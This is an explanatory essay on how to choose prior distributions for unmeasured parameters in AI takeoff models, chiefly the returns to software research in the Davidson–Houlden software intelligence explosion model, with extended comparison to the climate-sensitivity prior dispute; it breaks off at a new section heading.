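# Choosing prior distributions for AI takeoff parameters that data cannot pin down

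## What a takeoff model needs to be told and what nobody has measured

Takeoff is the transition from AI that can do AI research about as well as people to AI that far surpasses them. The word also refers to the speed of that transition, which is the subject of most of the disagreement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considered a transition of days or weeks plausible. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a burst of software progress would exceed a factor of ten.

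The argument depends on a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, and that labour produces still better AI. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the part of the loop that needs no new chips. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except the hardware, including its architecture, training method, data and the tools wrapped around the model. If a better algorithm halves the computing power that one automated researcher needs, the same data centre can run twice as many. If this feedback is strong enough, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI is improving its own software, while computing power stays fixed.

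Depletion works against the loop. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and each further gain takes more effort than the one before. Whether the loop outruns depletion depends on the size of each effect. Verbal argument can do little to settle that, so researchers use models.

### The Davidson–Houlden model

A compact one comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. The simulation starts on the day an AI company hands all of its AI research to AI. To fix ideas, the two suppose that thirty AI systems replace each human researcher, every one of them as capable as that person and thinking thirty times as fast, so that research labour rises 900-fold. The stock of chips stays as it was. Three equations then govern what happens:

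Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of AI software and Ṡ the rate at which it improves. R is research input, a blend of cognitive labour L and computing power for experiments C, and the exponent α sets the weight of labour in the blend. λ reduces the effect of research input to account for crowding, since a thousand researchers working at once get in each other's way. β is how much harder improvements become as software gets better. The growth rate on the first day determines the constants a, b, c and d. The last equation creates a feedback loop by making research labour proportional to the quality of the software.

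With C constant, R grows as S^α, and so the growth rate Ṡ/S is proportional to S^(λα−β). Double the software and the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα−β). The time to the next doubling changes by the inverse, 2^(β−λα). So the whole contest comes down to whether λα, the pull of extra labour, is bigger than β, the drag of depletion. Davidson and Houlden regroup the exponents into p = λα and r = λα/β, which gives a rule one can run on a pocket calculator:

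next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The parameter r, the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The parameter p measures diminishing returns to parallel labour. Doubling the number of researchers overnight multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, so at p = 0.3 the pace rises by 23%. When r equals 1, the acceleration threshold, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, and p affects only how sharply.

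Now some numbers. Davidson and Houlden take software to have doubled every three months in recent years. Their median guess for the initial speed-up, the factor by which software progress quickens when AI first takes over all the research, is 8. The first doubling after the handover therefore takes three-eighths of a month, a little over eleven days. At p = 0.3 the next ones go as follows, if r stays where it started:

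| Starting r | Factor per step | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.37 | 11.4 days | 15.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 258 |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 11.4 days | 11.0 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| 3.6 | 0.86 | 11.4 days | 9.8 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 |

The fast and slow cases look much alike for the first few doublings, but by the eleventh they differ by a factor of a hundred, solely because they have different values of r.

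The table also shows why the rule cannot be the whole model. With r above 1, the doubling times shrink geometrically, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, 82 days at r = 3.6 or about eleven months at r = 1.2, and software would then be infinitely good. To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden add a limit beyond which AI software cannot improve, and subtract a fixed amount from r at each doubling so that r reaches zero at the limit. On their median guesses, r starts at 1.2 and the limit is eleven orders of magnitude away. r then falls below 1 after a sixth of that distance, not quite two orders of magnitude, and progress slows from there. If r started at 3.6, progress would keep accelerating for 72% of the way. The straight-line decline is assumed for convenience, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from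 the limit for lack of huge experiments, or hold up until software has almost reached it.

The loop still speeds up progress when r is below 1. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson shows that if compute keeps growing at a steady rate, the loop multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − r), which is a doubling at r = 0.5 and a fivefold gain at r = 0.8. His quick best guess for this case, including faster growth in the number and quality of automated researchers, is that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast as today's. If software makes up half of AI progress, overall progress would be 2.1 times as fast.

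### From single values to distributions

The model needs four numbers that describe the world after full automation: the initial speed-up, r, p and the distance to effective limits. No one can look these up, but a modeler can give each one a prior, which is a probability distribution for a quantity before, or without, data that bear on it. For example, someone who says that the initial speed-up is as likely to be above 8 as below it has stated part of a prior.

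Davidson and Houlden mostly use the log-uniform distribution, which has a lowest and a highest value and gives equal probability to ranges between them that span the same ratio. For example, they place the initial speed-up between 2 and 32. That range contains four doublings, so 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 32 each get a quarter of the probability. A uniform distribution with the same bounds would put more than half of its probability between 16 and 32, because that interval is the widest. A common alternative is the lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. If its median is 8 and one standard deviation is a factor of two, about 68% of the probability falls between 4 and 16. About 2% lies above 32 and about 0.1% above 64, because a lognormal has no upper bound.

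A Monte Carlo simulation turns priors into a forecast by running the model many times, each time with inputs drawn from their distributions, and counting the outcomes. One draw might be a speed-up of 5, an r of 1.9, a p of 0.25 and a limit thirteen years of progress away. For each draw, the computer steps through the doublings until a simulated year is up and records how far software has progressed. If 5,700 runs out of 10,000 pass a given threshold, the model's probability of passing it is 57%.

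These are the ranges that Forethought fed in, drawing r and p independently of each other:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Diminishing returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |

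The effective compute used in AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a year of progress in the last row is also roughly an order of magnitude.

In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years did. Within four months, the shares were 41% and 12%. "Years of progress" here means progress at the recent overall rate, to which Davidson and Houlden assume software and compute have contributed equally. Producing three years of overall progress from software alone therefore takes six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. A constant speed-up of 8 would deliver 32 doublings in a year, so the initial speed-up can produce three years of progress without any further acceleration. Ten years of progress takes 80 doublings, which requires an initial speed-up near the top of its range or a period of substantial acceleration with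 enough room below the limit.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI takes over research gradually, starting from today's systems. Because this version starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain, they raised the range for r to between 0.57 and 5.1 and moved the limits out to between 9 and 19 years. The three-year figure barely changed, to 59%, while the ten-year figure rose to 32%. They ask readers to trust at most one significant figure in any of these numbers, which seems right.

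### Measured, extrapolated, guessed

The recent pace of software progress, which the table leaves out, is the best-supported input. One can measure it by comparing how much computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance with how much it needed some years earlier. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that image-recognition systems needed an eighteenth as much computing power to run in 2017 as in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The method works less well for new capabilities. For example, nobody has a good way to say how many doublings separate a raw language model from a chatbot that people want to talk to.

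Even here, published estimates for language models vary widely, from a 1.5-fold gain a year for the first stage of training small models (a doubling about every twenty months) to a tenfold gain for the whole process (about every three and a half months). The Forethought model's doubling time of three months implies a sixteenfold gain a year. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since Davidson and Houlden count gains from running models more efficiently and from new abilities, as well as from more efficient training. An error in the assumed pace partly cancels, because the pace sets both the length of the first doubling and the length of a "year of progress".

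The value of r, the returns to research, is an extrapolation. Economists can estimate past values by comparing growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency, and Davidson and Houlden adjust such estimates for conditions after automation. Good time series on software research are rare, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that put substantial probability on values above 1, but are so uncertain that values below 1 are also plausible. They regard the data as weak and the models as misspecified. All these estimates also describe human researchers with a growing supply of chips, whereas after full automation the researchers would be AI systems and, in this model,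 the supply of chips would be fixed.

The estimate of the initial speed-up is partly extrapolation and partly guesswork. Five AI researchers, asked directly how much faster all AI progress would become, gave answers from 2 to 20 times, which Davidson and Houlden convert into a tenfold speed-up for software. When asked about each source of the gain separately, the same researchers gave answers that implied 28-fold. Another team arrived at 21-fold from interviews about how badly a cut in computing power would hurt progress. The model's own equations give 15-fold, because having thirty times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having each of them think thirty times faster multiplies it by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8, lower than all four figures, partly because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easier improvements before full automation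 arrives. Correcting for this is sensible, but the size of the correction is a judgment.

They claim even less for p. They say they know of no good evidence on the crowding exponent λ, and they use 0.6, with an assumed weight of one half for labour. The distance to effective limits is the most speculative estimate. They estimate that AI at the moment of full automation will need two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to learn as efficiently as a person does, and that a further four to ten are possible after that. They get the second range by multiplying conjectured gains, such as perhaps 3 to 300 times from better teaching material and perhaps 3 to 100 times from escaping the physical constraints on a brain. For comparison, the largest recorded gain in training efficiency they could find is two orders of magnitude over three years.

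An unanchored parameter is a model input whose value nobody has observed in the conditions that matter, and which nobody can infer from data without a guess. All four parameters in the table are unanchored by this definition. Regressions provide estimates of r, but only for human research communities, and applying those estimates to a research community made of AI requires a guess. An input such as the recent pace of software progress is anchored even if it is badly measured, because better records would improve the estimate.

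### What data from 2026 can constrain

The best test of how far current evidence reaches comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power, and they express the answer in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. Acceleration sustains itself if

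(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Substituting the Davidson–Houlden equations into this formula reduces the product to λα/β, which is r. So the two models share a threshold, and the newer one splits r into parts that researchers can try to measure separately.

Two of the three terms have estimates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and research staff and computing power for experiments seem to have done the same, which puts the return to research at about 1. For the last term, the group uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places many benchmark results on a single scale. They define capability as the exponential of the index, and the historical relation between the index and training compute then gives about 6.5. They have almost no evidence on the middle term, which is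 how much more research gets done when the AI improves, so they calculate how large it would need to be for the product of the three terms to pass 1. This happens if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by 15%.

The actual figure appears to be lower, based on a rough check. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift from using the company's Claude models in the spring of 2026. That works out to 9% per point over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which makes the product a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, so the true value for that period was probably lower still. If their model is roughly right, this is evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

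It is much less informative about r on the day AI takes over the research. The response of research effort to AI capability depends on how much of the research AI does, which full automation changes. In one version of the calculation in the same work, the missing term equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, multiplied by a factor that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. For the term to reach 0.15, the share would have to be at least one half. Nobody outside the companies knows what the share is. OpenAI has said that the fraction of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months. A measurement of today's loop therefore captures a number that is changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect that number to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to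 GPT-2 did.

Other evidence points towards lower returns. When a group at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found easy improvements quickly but stalled after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns to spending on human labour fell off much more slowly. If AI researchers run out of improvements sooner than human ones, an r estimated from human history is too high. The estimate of about 1 for the return to research is also doubtful, because it comes from dividing one growth rate by another. This is strictly valid only while progress is steady, which by definition it is not during a takeoff.

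Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If good new algorithms help only on ever larger machines, then with a fixed number of chips, automated researchers could keep discovering algorithms but have nothing to run them on, and capability would level off. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit big machines because they kept getting bigger machines, and that AI working under a fixed budget might look for a different kind and find them. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the recent record contains no period of constant frontier compute that could show which of the two happens.

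## Choosing the quantity over which to spread ignorance

Suppose a modeler knows only that r, the returns to software research, lies between 0.4 and 3.6, and wants a prior that treats every value in that range alike. What "alike" means depends on the scale the modeler chooses. A uniform prior on r gives equal probability to equal distances, so r is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. A log-uniform prior, like those Forethought uses, gives equal probability to equal ratios. The modeler could also spread probability evenly over 1/r, the number of times cumulative research effort has to double for software to double once.

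The reciprocal may look contrived, but it measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and it is the form in which the parameter enters the doubling-time rule, whose exponent is p(1/r − 1). A person who worries about depletion will tend to think in 1/r. A person who wonders what a much larger research workforce would deliver will tend to think in r. Here is what a flat prior on each scale implies:

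| Flat over | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 | Chance that r is above 2.4 | 11th doubling at the median r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 2.0 | 81% | 37.5% | 4 days |
| log r | 1.2 | 58% | 18.5% | 8 days |
| 1/r | 0.72 | 32.5% | 6% | 26 days |

On the ordinary scale, values above 1, which correspond to acceleration, fill 2.6 of the 3.2 units in the range. In natural logarithms they fill 1.28 of 2.20. The reciprocal runs from 0.28 to 2.5, and acceleration corresponds to values below 1, which fill 0.72 of the 2.22 units. Every row uses the same information, yet the probability of acceleration falls from about four in five to about one in three. The last column applies the doubling-time rule with a first doubling of 11.4 days, p at 0.3 and r held constant.

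A prior flat over r has the same density everywhere, one flat over log r has a density proportional to 1/r, and one flat over 1/r has a density proportional to 1/r². The top of the range is nine times the bottom, so the density at the top equals the density at the bottom under the first prior, is a ninth of it under the second, and is an eighty-first of it under the third.

*Comment on "Bayesian Analysis of Pentaquark Signals from CLAS Data"* (2008), part of a dispute in particle physics, states that choosing a prior for a parameter means choosing the metric in which that prior is uniform. Any smooth prior is flat on some scale, so a modeler who reports a flat prior says almost nothing without also naming the scale. The physicists criticized in the comment had given no reason for their choice of scale.

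### The principle of indifference

Pierre-Simon Laplace relied on the idea that equal ignorance calls for equal probabilities, which John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in 1921. The principle works well for a die, because the six faces make an obvious list of cases, but a continuous quantity has no such list.

Keynes gave an example with the same reciprocal relationship as r and 1/r. Suppose the specific volume of a substance, its volume per unit of mass, lies between 1 and 3. Indifference over specific volume makes it as likely to be below 2 as above. But density is the reciprocal of specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and indifference over density makes it as likely to be below 2/3 as above. A density of 2/3 corresponds to a specific volume of 1.5, so the median specific volume would have to be both 2 and 1.5, which is impossible.

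The best-known case is Bertrand's paradox, which the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. It concerns the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints evenly around the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a point evenly along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint evenly over the whole disc. The answers differ because "at random" does not specify how to pick the chord.

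With chords, we can choose a procedure and test it. The physicist Edwin Jaynes and a colleague threw broom straws at a circle on the floor, and their counts agreed with a probability of 1/2. We can't run a similar test for r, because it will have only one value when AI takes over AI research, and there is no population of takeoffs from which that value is drawn.

### Three rules that choose the scale automatically

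Statisticians have tried to avoid leaving this choice to the modeler. They often call the resulting priors "objective", in the sense that they come from an algorithm rather than from somebody's beliefs (Bickel, 2020, *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors*).

Harold Jeffreys proposed the most famous of these algorithms in 1946. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the data could distinguish one value of the parameter from its neighbours. The rule is attractive because, unlike the approach in the table above, it gives the same prior whether it is applied to r or to 1/r.

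The trouble is that Fisher information comes from a likelihood, a formula for how probable each possible set of data is given each value of the parameter. Jeffreys' rule therefore needs an experiment. Historical estimates of r divide the growth of software, counted in doublings, by the growth of cumulative research effort, so one can imagine a few:

- The analyst knows the growth of effort exactly and measures the growth of software with a normal error of fixed size. The estimate of r is then equally precise everywhere, Jeffreys' prior is flat over r, and the chance of acceleration is 81%.
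- The analyst knows the growth of software exactly and the fixed error is in the growth of effort. The measurement is now a multiple of 1/r plus noise, so Jeffreys' prior is flat over 1/r, which gives 32.5%.
- The error is a percentage of whatever the analyst measures. Jeffreys' prior is flat over log r, which gives 58%.

So the rule can give any of the three original answers, depending on where we assume the measurement error lies. All three experiments are also about human researchers, so there is no likelihood to start from for r after full automation.

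Reference priors, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979, have the same difficulty. A reference prior is the one under which we would expect to learn the most from the data, so finding it also requires a model of the data. For a single parameter and well-behaved data, it is usually the same as Jeffreys' prior. In a passage that the pentaquark comment quotes, Bernardo regarded such priors as one part of a healthy check on how much the choice of prior matters.

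Jaynes's method of transformation groups, from 1968, does not require a data model. The modeler lists the changes that would leave a problem essentially the same, then accepts only a prior that keeps its form under all of them. For example, a prior expressing ignorance about a length should have the same form in inches as in centimetres. If f is the density, it must stay the same when every length is multiplied by any positive constant c, which requires f(cx) = f(x)/c. Only a density proportional to 1/x, the log-uniform distribution, meets this requirement, which gives an argument for a logarithmic scale that needs no measurements.

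Jaynes's argument suits a pure scale quantity, such as the length of a doubling in days, but it does not carry over to r. Because r is a ratio of doublings to doublings, it has no units, and counting in tenfold increases would give the same number. Multiplying r by 3 therefore changes the problem itself. A value of 0.5 becomes 1.5, which crosses the threshold at 1 between a software feedback loop that dies out and one that accelerates. There is no reason to require that the prior look the same after such a change.

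A looser version of the argument still holds. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, calls a logarithmic prior reasonable for a parameter whose value might vary over orders of magnitude, because such a prior has no scale. His parameter was the probability that intelligence arises on a planet, which could be one in a hundred or one in 10^100, whereas the range for r spans just under one order of magnitude.

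*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) derives a 1/λ prior, which is uniform on a logarithmic scale, for the rate λ at which life appears. The derivation starts from two conditions on what the prior should imply about the outcome, but it still leaves the lowest value of λ to the modeler's judgment. The paper also rejects power-law priors of this kind as objective priors for the problem.

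### How far the log-uniform prior escapes the problem

One advantage of the log-uniform prior is that it gives the same answer, 58%, whether someone works in r or in 1/r. Since log(1/r) is −log r, taking the reciprocal only reverses the log scale, and a flat distribution stays flat. Keynes's puzzle about volume and density therefore does not arise. The same holds for r², the square root of r, and any fixed multiple of r. This is a good reason to prefer the log-uniform prior to a distribution flat over r, if those are the only two options.

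But the protection covers only powers and multiples, and people also describe research returns in other ways. One natural description is how many times better software gets when cumulative research doubles, which is 2^r and runs from about 1.3 to 12 over the range in question. Another is the factor by which cumulative research must grow for software to become twice as good, which is 2^(1/r) and runs from about 1.2 to 5.7. Both quantities are positive and vary severalfold, so a modeler might well give either one a log-uniform prior.

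A log-uniform prior on 2^r, the gain from doubling research, is flat over r, because the logarithm of 2^r is proportional to r. It gives an 81% chance of acceleration. A log-uniform prior on the effort needed for a doubling is flat over 1/r and gives a 32.5% chance. A log-uniform prior can therefore reproduce every row of the table, depending on which quantity the modeler applies it to. Anyone who defends 58% has to defend r as the right quantity, and the reciprocal symmetry does not justify that choice.

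Splitting r into parts also changes the answer. Since r is λα/β, a modeler could give λα and β separate log-uniform priors, each covering a factor of three, chosen so that r again runs from 0.4 to 3.6 around a median of 1.2. If the two are independent, the chance of acceleration is 65%. Extreme values of r now require both parts to be extreme, so more of the probability lies near the median, which is above 1.

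### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have been through the same argument, over a number on which a good deal of policy depends. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the global average temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide. An American panel under Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979. Without feedbacks the warming would be about 1.2°C. Water vapour, clouds and melting ice amplify it, and if f is the total strength of those feedbacks, then

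sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

Therefore, 1 − f is proportional to the reciprocal of sensitivity, and a prior that is flat over feedback is also flat over that reciprocal. Choosing between a flat prior on feedback and one on sensitivity is the same problem as choosing between r and 1/r, but in another field.

*Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) showed how much the upper bound on climate sensitivity depends on which quantity is given a flat prior. The analysis used a simple model of the planet's energy balance with two unknowns, the sensitivity and the rate at which heat mixes down into the ocean. It constrained them with two observed quantities, the warming that greenhouse gases caused in the twentieth century and the climate's effective heat capacity. With a prior flat over sensitivity, the 5–95% range reached 11.6°C. In an earlier version of the analysis,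 which David Frame and Myles Allen presented in 2004, a prior flat over the observed quantities cut the upper bound by more than half, and a prior flat over feedback also gave a low bound.

Frame and colleagues proposed solving this problem with a prior that is flat over whatever quantity one wants to know. They argued that readers of a study expect to learn what it adds for someone who knew nothing about that quantity before. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed the proposal in its 2007 report, and *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (Lewis 2014) describes how this changed one set of results. Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory had estimated sensitivity from satellite measurements. Their assumptions about error amounted to a prior almost flat over feedback, which gave a median of about 1.5°C and a 95% upper bound of about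 3.5°C. When the IPCC restated the same measurements with a prior flat over sensitivity, the median rose to 2.4°C and the upper bound to 14.2°C.

Nic Lewis is a party to the dispute, and his own estimates of sensitivity tend to be low. But the fourfold increase in the upper bound does not depend on who is right, because only the prior changed.

#### What Annan and Hargreaves objected to

The climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves attacked the proposal for several years. In a blog post, *comment on frame et al* (2006), Annan praised the demonstration that natural-looking descriptions of ignorance lead to very different conclusions, but he objected to the proposed solution. Annan and Hargreaves's preprint *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* makes the fuller case, starting with what the flat prior implies before anyone looks at data. No climate scientist had held the views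 it implies. A prior spread evenly from 0 to 20°C puts 70% of the probability above 6°C. One cut off at 10°C still puts 40% there, and makes the sensitivity more than twice as likely to lie outside Charney's range as inside it.

Their other objection is that the proposal can give the same event two different probabilities. Suppose a single measurement of an unknown X gives 2, with a standard error of 0.5. A prior flat over X then gives a 2.3% chance that X exceeds 3. Someone who wants to know X⁴ would follow the proposal by using a prior flat over X⁴, which gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ exceeds 81. But X⁴ exceeds 81 exactly when X exceeds 3. Annan and Hargreaves point out that a person with both beliefs would accept a pair of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

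The same problem is worse for r, because no measurement keeps the two answers close. Someone who applies the proposal to r will pay up to 81 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if r is above 1. If they apply it to 1/r instead, they will pay up to 67.5 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if r is below 1. Exactly one ticket wins, so they can end up paying £1.48 for a pair that returns £1.

Annan and Hargreaves recommended using a prior for climate sensitivity that somebody could believe. They took one from a survey of experts, updated it with the satellite data, and got a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 3.6°C. When they tried a more pessimistic prior, with 15% of its probability above 6°C, the range widened only to 1.3 to 4.2°C. They had not ruled out high values in advance, since invented data pointing to a sensitivity of about 9°C would have moved the range to between 6.4 and 14.3°C.

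They did not claim to have found the right prior. In *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), a post about the paper's acceptance, Annan wrote that the choice of prior has no simple solution and that the heavy-tailed one they had used was hard to recommend. In *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), Judith Curry, also a climate scientist, quotes the statement in the published version (2011) that there is "no prior that genuinely represents a state of complete ignorance". But she argued that if ignorance cannot be put into a prior, a single distribution for sensitivity misleads, and researchers should look to methods that express ignorance directly, for instance by giving upper and lower bounds on a probability.

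#### Whether a prior describes a belief

Lewis considered the flat prior and the expert priors all faulty because each pulls the answer away from what the data alone would support. He recommended Jeffreys' prior instead. When he re-analysed the work by Frame and colleagues, he got a median of 2.4°C and found that the flat prior raised the median by almost half and the 95% upper bound nearly threefold. He also found that the original calculation had mistakenly used probability distributions instead of likelihoods. In a 2014 correction, Frame and colleagues accepted this and also fixed an error in the ocean data. These corrections raised the upper bound under the flat prior from 11.6 to 14.5°C. Their main conclusion, that prior assumptions explained the marked differences between published upper bounds, still held.

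Jeffreys' prior for this problem looks odd, with a density that falls to less than a hundredth of its peak by a sensitivity of 5°C. Lewis expected most climate scientists to call it ridiculous, but argued that they misunderstand it, because its shape reflects how informative the data are at each value, not how plausible that value is. The statistician Andrew Gelman disagreed in *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015). He wrote that a prior is a model of the world like any other part of the analysis, and that there is no reason to expect Jeffreys' prior to be a good one in any given case.

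For climate, either position is defensible. Lewis's is coherent for someone who wants to report what a single dataset contributes. A takeoff modeler cannot adopt it, because the prior on r enters the simulation with no data to correct it. Whatever its shape, that prior serves as a belief about r in the forecast.

#### Feedback and the long tail

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, gave feedback f a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of climate models, and converted it into warming with the formula above. The median warming is 3.4°C. Feedback one standard deviation below the mean gives 2.5°C, and one standard deviation above gives 5.5°C. The central 95% runs from 2.0°C to 12.6°C. The symmetric distribution over feedback becomes very lopsided over warming because warming rises ever more steeply as f approaches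 1. Roe and Baker note that their result is algebraically the same as an estimate that begins with a prior flat over feedback, so the long tail appears even on the scale that gives lower bounds, and a prior flat over sensitivity makes it longer.

Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of warming. Hannart et al. (2009) replied that, within Roe and Baker's own framework, it narrows the range almost in proportion. The formula supports Hannart et al. for the outer range, since with half the standard deviation the central 95% runs from 2.5 to 5.4°C. Roe and Armour (2011) then reexamined the assumptions behind the lopsided shape, which others had also questioned, and pointed out that observations and simulations both produce it.

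When r is below 1 and computing power keeps growing, the pace is multiplied by 1/(1 − r), the same formula with r in place of f. If r lies between 0.4 and 0.9, the multiplier lies between 1.7 and 10. A prior flat over r then gives a 20% chance of a multiplier above 5, while a prior flat over the multiplier gives a 60% chance.

#### What settled the matter, as far as anything did

A large 2020 assessment led by Steven Sherwood put flat priors on the individual feedbacks in its main calculation and tested a flat prior on climate sensitivity as one of several alternatives. The main calculation gave a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C, and the upper bound did not exceed 5.7°C in any of the tests. Thirteen years earlier, the choice of scale had moved an upper bound from 3.5 to 14.2°C. Statisticians had still not agreed on a rule for choosing the prior, but the prior mattered less because the assessment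 could combine evidence from the physics of feedbacks, historical warming and the distant past.

That remedy is not available for r, so the gap between 81% and 32.5% will not narrow until someone can measure returns to research when AI does the research.

### Choosing by evidence and mechanism

A usable rule is to put the prior on the quantity that the evidence or mechanism bears on most directly, and to calculate everything else from it. With only one prior, working in terms of r or 1/r cannot give conflicting answers, and the modeler cannot be led to accept a pair of bets that together guarantee a loss.

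In the climate case, the rule favours putting the prior on feedback. Roe and Baker observe that the feedback factors of separate processes add up, while their contributions to warming do not. A researcher who studies clouds can therefore say how uncertain the cloud term in f is without knowing the other feedbacks, but would need to know them all to say how many degrees of warming clouds contribute.

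The rule favours using log r for two reasons. First, the model defines r as the product of λ and α divided by β, so an error in any of them changes r by a factor, and factors add on a logarithmic scale. Second, the measurements behind historical estimates also disagree by factors. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, nearly a sixfold difference when counted in doublings, and that difference carries directly into the numerator of r. Working in log r is therefore defensible, and the 58% is better supported than the other two figures. But these reasons do not imply that the distribution should be flat in log r, and the 65% from the two-part calculation is a hint that it may not be.

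A modeler with different evidence could reasonably choose a different quantity. Suppose the modeler had asked researchers how much more work the next doubling of software will take, and received answers such as "one and a half times as much as the last one" or "three times as much". These answers are estimates of the effort multiple 2^(1/r). If they are spread evenly on a log scale, the natural prior is flat over 1/r, and acceleration becomes the less likely outcome. This choice is legitimate because the modeler can point to the question the researchers answered.

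The distance to effective limits is an easier case. Davidson and Houlden's estimate is a product of conjectured gains, so orders of magnitude are the natural unit, and their prior is already roughly uniform in them. A prior uniform over the level of software would put 90% of its probability in the last of the ten orders of magnitude that the range covers. Replacing their uniform prior with a log-uniform one over the same 6 to 16 years, however, would only move the median from 11 to 9.8. The choice between these two scales matters much less when the highest value is less than three times the lowest.

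The rule does not settle which quantity to use for the initial speed-up, because there is direct evidence on both the total and its parts, and the evidence conflicts. Asking researchers about the total gave a tenfold figure, while asking them about the parts gave a 28-fold figure. The modeler has to judge which kind of question people answer better.

Knowledge of a mechanism can also show that the obvious cases should not get equal probability. Bickel imagines a machine that assembles shapes at random until one resembles a regular solid, and then uses it as a die. The die has 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 sides. Assembling a twenty-sided solid takes more coincidences than assembling a four-sided one, so the prior should favour fewer sides instead of giving each possibility a fifth of the probability, though the example does not determine how strongly. Lacki reasons in a similar way about extraterrestrial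 intelligence. Nobody knows how many separate conditions have to hold before intelligence arises, so he spreads his prior over a doubly logarithmic scale. This gives an 18% probability that aliens exist within the observable universe, but the figure ranges from 1.4% to 47% under other assumptions about the lowest possible value and the number of chances per planet.

A modeler who doesn't choose a quantity over which to spread ignorance has usually still assumed a prior. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) shows that many published estimates that seemed to rest on informal reasoning are equivalent to a standard calculation with an unstated prior. The same can happen in a takeoff model when the code draws λ, α and β without anyone checking the distribution this implies for r. Writing down that distribution takes a few lines,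 and it lets a reader see whether the chance of acceleration was 58%, 65% or something else before the simulation began. A modeler with no argument for one scale over another should run the simulation once on each.

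## Setting the lowest and highest values without data

The lowest and highest values of a prior matter about as much as its scale. Suppose a log-uniform prior on r, the returns to software research, starts at 0.4. The chance that r is above 1, which means progress accelerates, is 43% if the prior ends at 2, 58% if it ends at 3.6, as in Forethought's model, and 72% if it ends at 10. There are no measurements of r after full automation, so both values have to be chosen on other grounds.

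### What logic and physics rule out

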